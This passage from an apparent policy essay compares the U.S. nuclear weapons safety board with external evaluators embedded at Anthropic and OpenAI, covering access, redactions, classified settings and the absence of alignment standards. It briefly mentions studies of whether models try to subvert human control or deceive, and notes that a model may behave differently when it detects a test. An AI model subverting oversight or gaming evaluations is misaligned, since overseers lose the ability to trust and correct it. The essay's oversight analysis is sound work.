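The staff have kept working. *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk* (Shetty, 2025) describes a report on the main plutonium building at Los Alamos that the board sent to DOE in October 2025. Before leaving, Summers gave senior officials the power to require reports from DOE, according to Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor. The board therefore still has inspectors with a legal right of access, though it has lost its authority to make recommendations. But a president can disable much of the board by not nominating members.

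### Assessors inside AI companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" and compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. A month later the company announced it was giving this access to staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

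Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Evaluators can see the private material and publish their conclusions. Similarly, the safety board can see state secrets and publish its conclusions.

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They held about fifteen interviews and took no payment, though Anthropic let them use its models for free, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

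METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose the removal, and included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. On the same day, METR partly disagreed with Anthropic's risk report in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic thus allowed an unwelcome finding to appear, although readers cannot check much of the evidence from METR's visit.

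OpenAI announced four assessors on November 16, and their work is closer to alignment evaluation:

- Apollo Research has six people at the company for four months. They are investigating whether models try to subvert human control, and whether anyone would notice.
- METR is looking for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful results.
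- Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, has six weeks from early December to judge how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and manipulation.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers and publish some of what it learns.

| | Access | What the public may not see | Who has to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety board | Whatever it considers necessary, by law | Classified information | The Energy Secretary, in public, if the board can issue a formal recommendation |
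| METR at Anthropic | Employee-like, by agreement | Non-public information that Anthropic redacts | Nobody, as far as is known |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and staff | Confidential information that OpenAI redacts, and some of what staff say | Nobody, as far as is known |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, and selected tests and records | Non-public information that OpenAI redacts, and all results on internal-only models | Nobody, but a board committee receives the full report |

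Apollo's terms rule out redactions made simply because a finding is unfavourable. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, they also bar Apollo from publishing what it learns from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can tell readers when OpenAI declines to confirm something.

The restriction on internal-only models matters more. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that its team will examine at least one such model but may publish results only on released ones. Yet companies use their newest models internally first, and Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks may arise at that stage. OpenAI also approves Transluce's staff and decides on any request for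 more access.

Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of Sam Altman's pledge in September to match Anthropic's employee-level access. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects to Anthropic's arrangement too, because some METR staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, as METR has acknowledged, and because Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. The second objection is more serious. The safety board has no enforcement power either, but DOE cannot end its oversight.

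### The same assessors on a classified cluster

An AI company could not grant this access on a classified cluster. The cluster's owner would have to admit the assessors, who would first need clearances. Anthropic's facility clearance took 18 months, so the time scheduled for a four-month assessment could run out before the assessors gained access.

They would then face two sets of redactions, because the company would protect its trade secrets and the government its classified information. METR might then lose its right to say what is missing. Some of Anthropic's redactions were already difficult for METR to describe without revealing what they concealed, and a description of a classified finding may itself be classified. Transluce's full report will go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but a report on a classified model would need a reader with a clearance and some independence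 from the laboratory, such as an inspector general or a congressional committee.

Legal powers like the safety board's would solve several of these problems. Permanent staff with clearances would not have to start again with each model, and a statutory right of access would let them in without the laboratory's invitation. CAISI, the civilian testing body, has no such right. The board itself could not easily do this work, because its remit is nuclear hazards, which seems to exclude a computer like Venado. But if a laboratory used an AI model to help analyse the safety of a plutonium building, the board's staff could presumably ask how anyone had checked the model's answers.

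### Judging safety without agreed standards

Nuclear safety has standards that an outsider can apply. For example, DOE assigns a building to a hazard category by comparing the amount of radioactive material inside with published thresholds. The board's staff can repeat the calculation from the inventory. They still argue with DOE about what could go wrong, but both sides can usually agree on what they are measuring.

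Alignment evaluation has nothing comparable. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that no settled methods exist for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but their training may have just taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra, who works at METR, thinks most of the companies' safety claims are too vague to verify, and that assessors should focus on producing new evidence and publishing as much of it as possible.

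Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) is more optimistic about checking claims. It proposes that developers make specific safety claims and that evaluators try to verify or disprove them. It borrows many of its principles from auditing in other high-stakes industries. Apollo's work at OpenAI should show whether this approach is practical, since it tests claims about, for example, whether training gave the models an incentive to subvert control.

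Secrecy does more harm when there are no standards. If an engineer with a clearance reports that a building fails a published standard, outsiders can understand the finding without seeing the secret drawings. But to understand an alignment evaluator's report that a model seems trustworthy, outsiders need to see how the evaluator reached that judgement. A board for classified AI would therefore have to release more of its evidence than the nuclear board does, or its conclusions would mean little to anyone without a clearance.

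### Whether national security lowers the bar

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) argues that standards for military AI are missing partly because AI companies and safety organisations have pushed older standards aside. The argument begins with Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer who later helped found the study of technological risk. Starr thought experts should estimate a risk and society should decide how much of it to accept. For nuclear power, he suggested an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people.

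Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI developers now do both jobs, and that they cite a supposed race with China and speculative catastrophes to justify rapid military adoption. Developers also use terms such as "red-teaming" and "safety case" more loosely than safety engineers do, which can make a system appear to meet a standard that nobody has applied to it. Armed forces then adopt systems that the older standards would have ruled out, which harms national security because adversaries can exploit the systems' weaknesses.

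The best reply is that the older thresholds only work if someone can estimate how often a system will fail. Engineers can estimate a pump's failure rate by testing many pumps. An AI model's test record is a poorer guide, because the model may behave differently when it detects a test. Cotra was not responding to Khlaaf and Myers West, but her account of the missing methods suggests that the older standards cannot simply replace alignment research. Khlaaf and Myers West could answer that armed forces should not rely on a system whose failure rate nobody can estimate. That argument is persuasive for a weapon, but less so for an assistant that helps a physicist write code.

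Their view of who should decide is well founded. However, the pressure to accept more risk does not always come from the developer. Anthropic was more cautious than the Pentagon in their dispute over autonomous weapons. The nuclear industry's work on risk thresholds also did not keep the weapons plants safe. The Department of Energy was judging the safety of its own plants, largely in secret, and Congress eventually decided that an outside body had to examine them.
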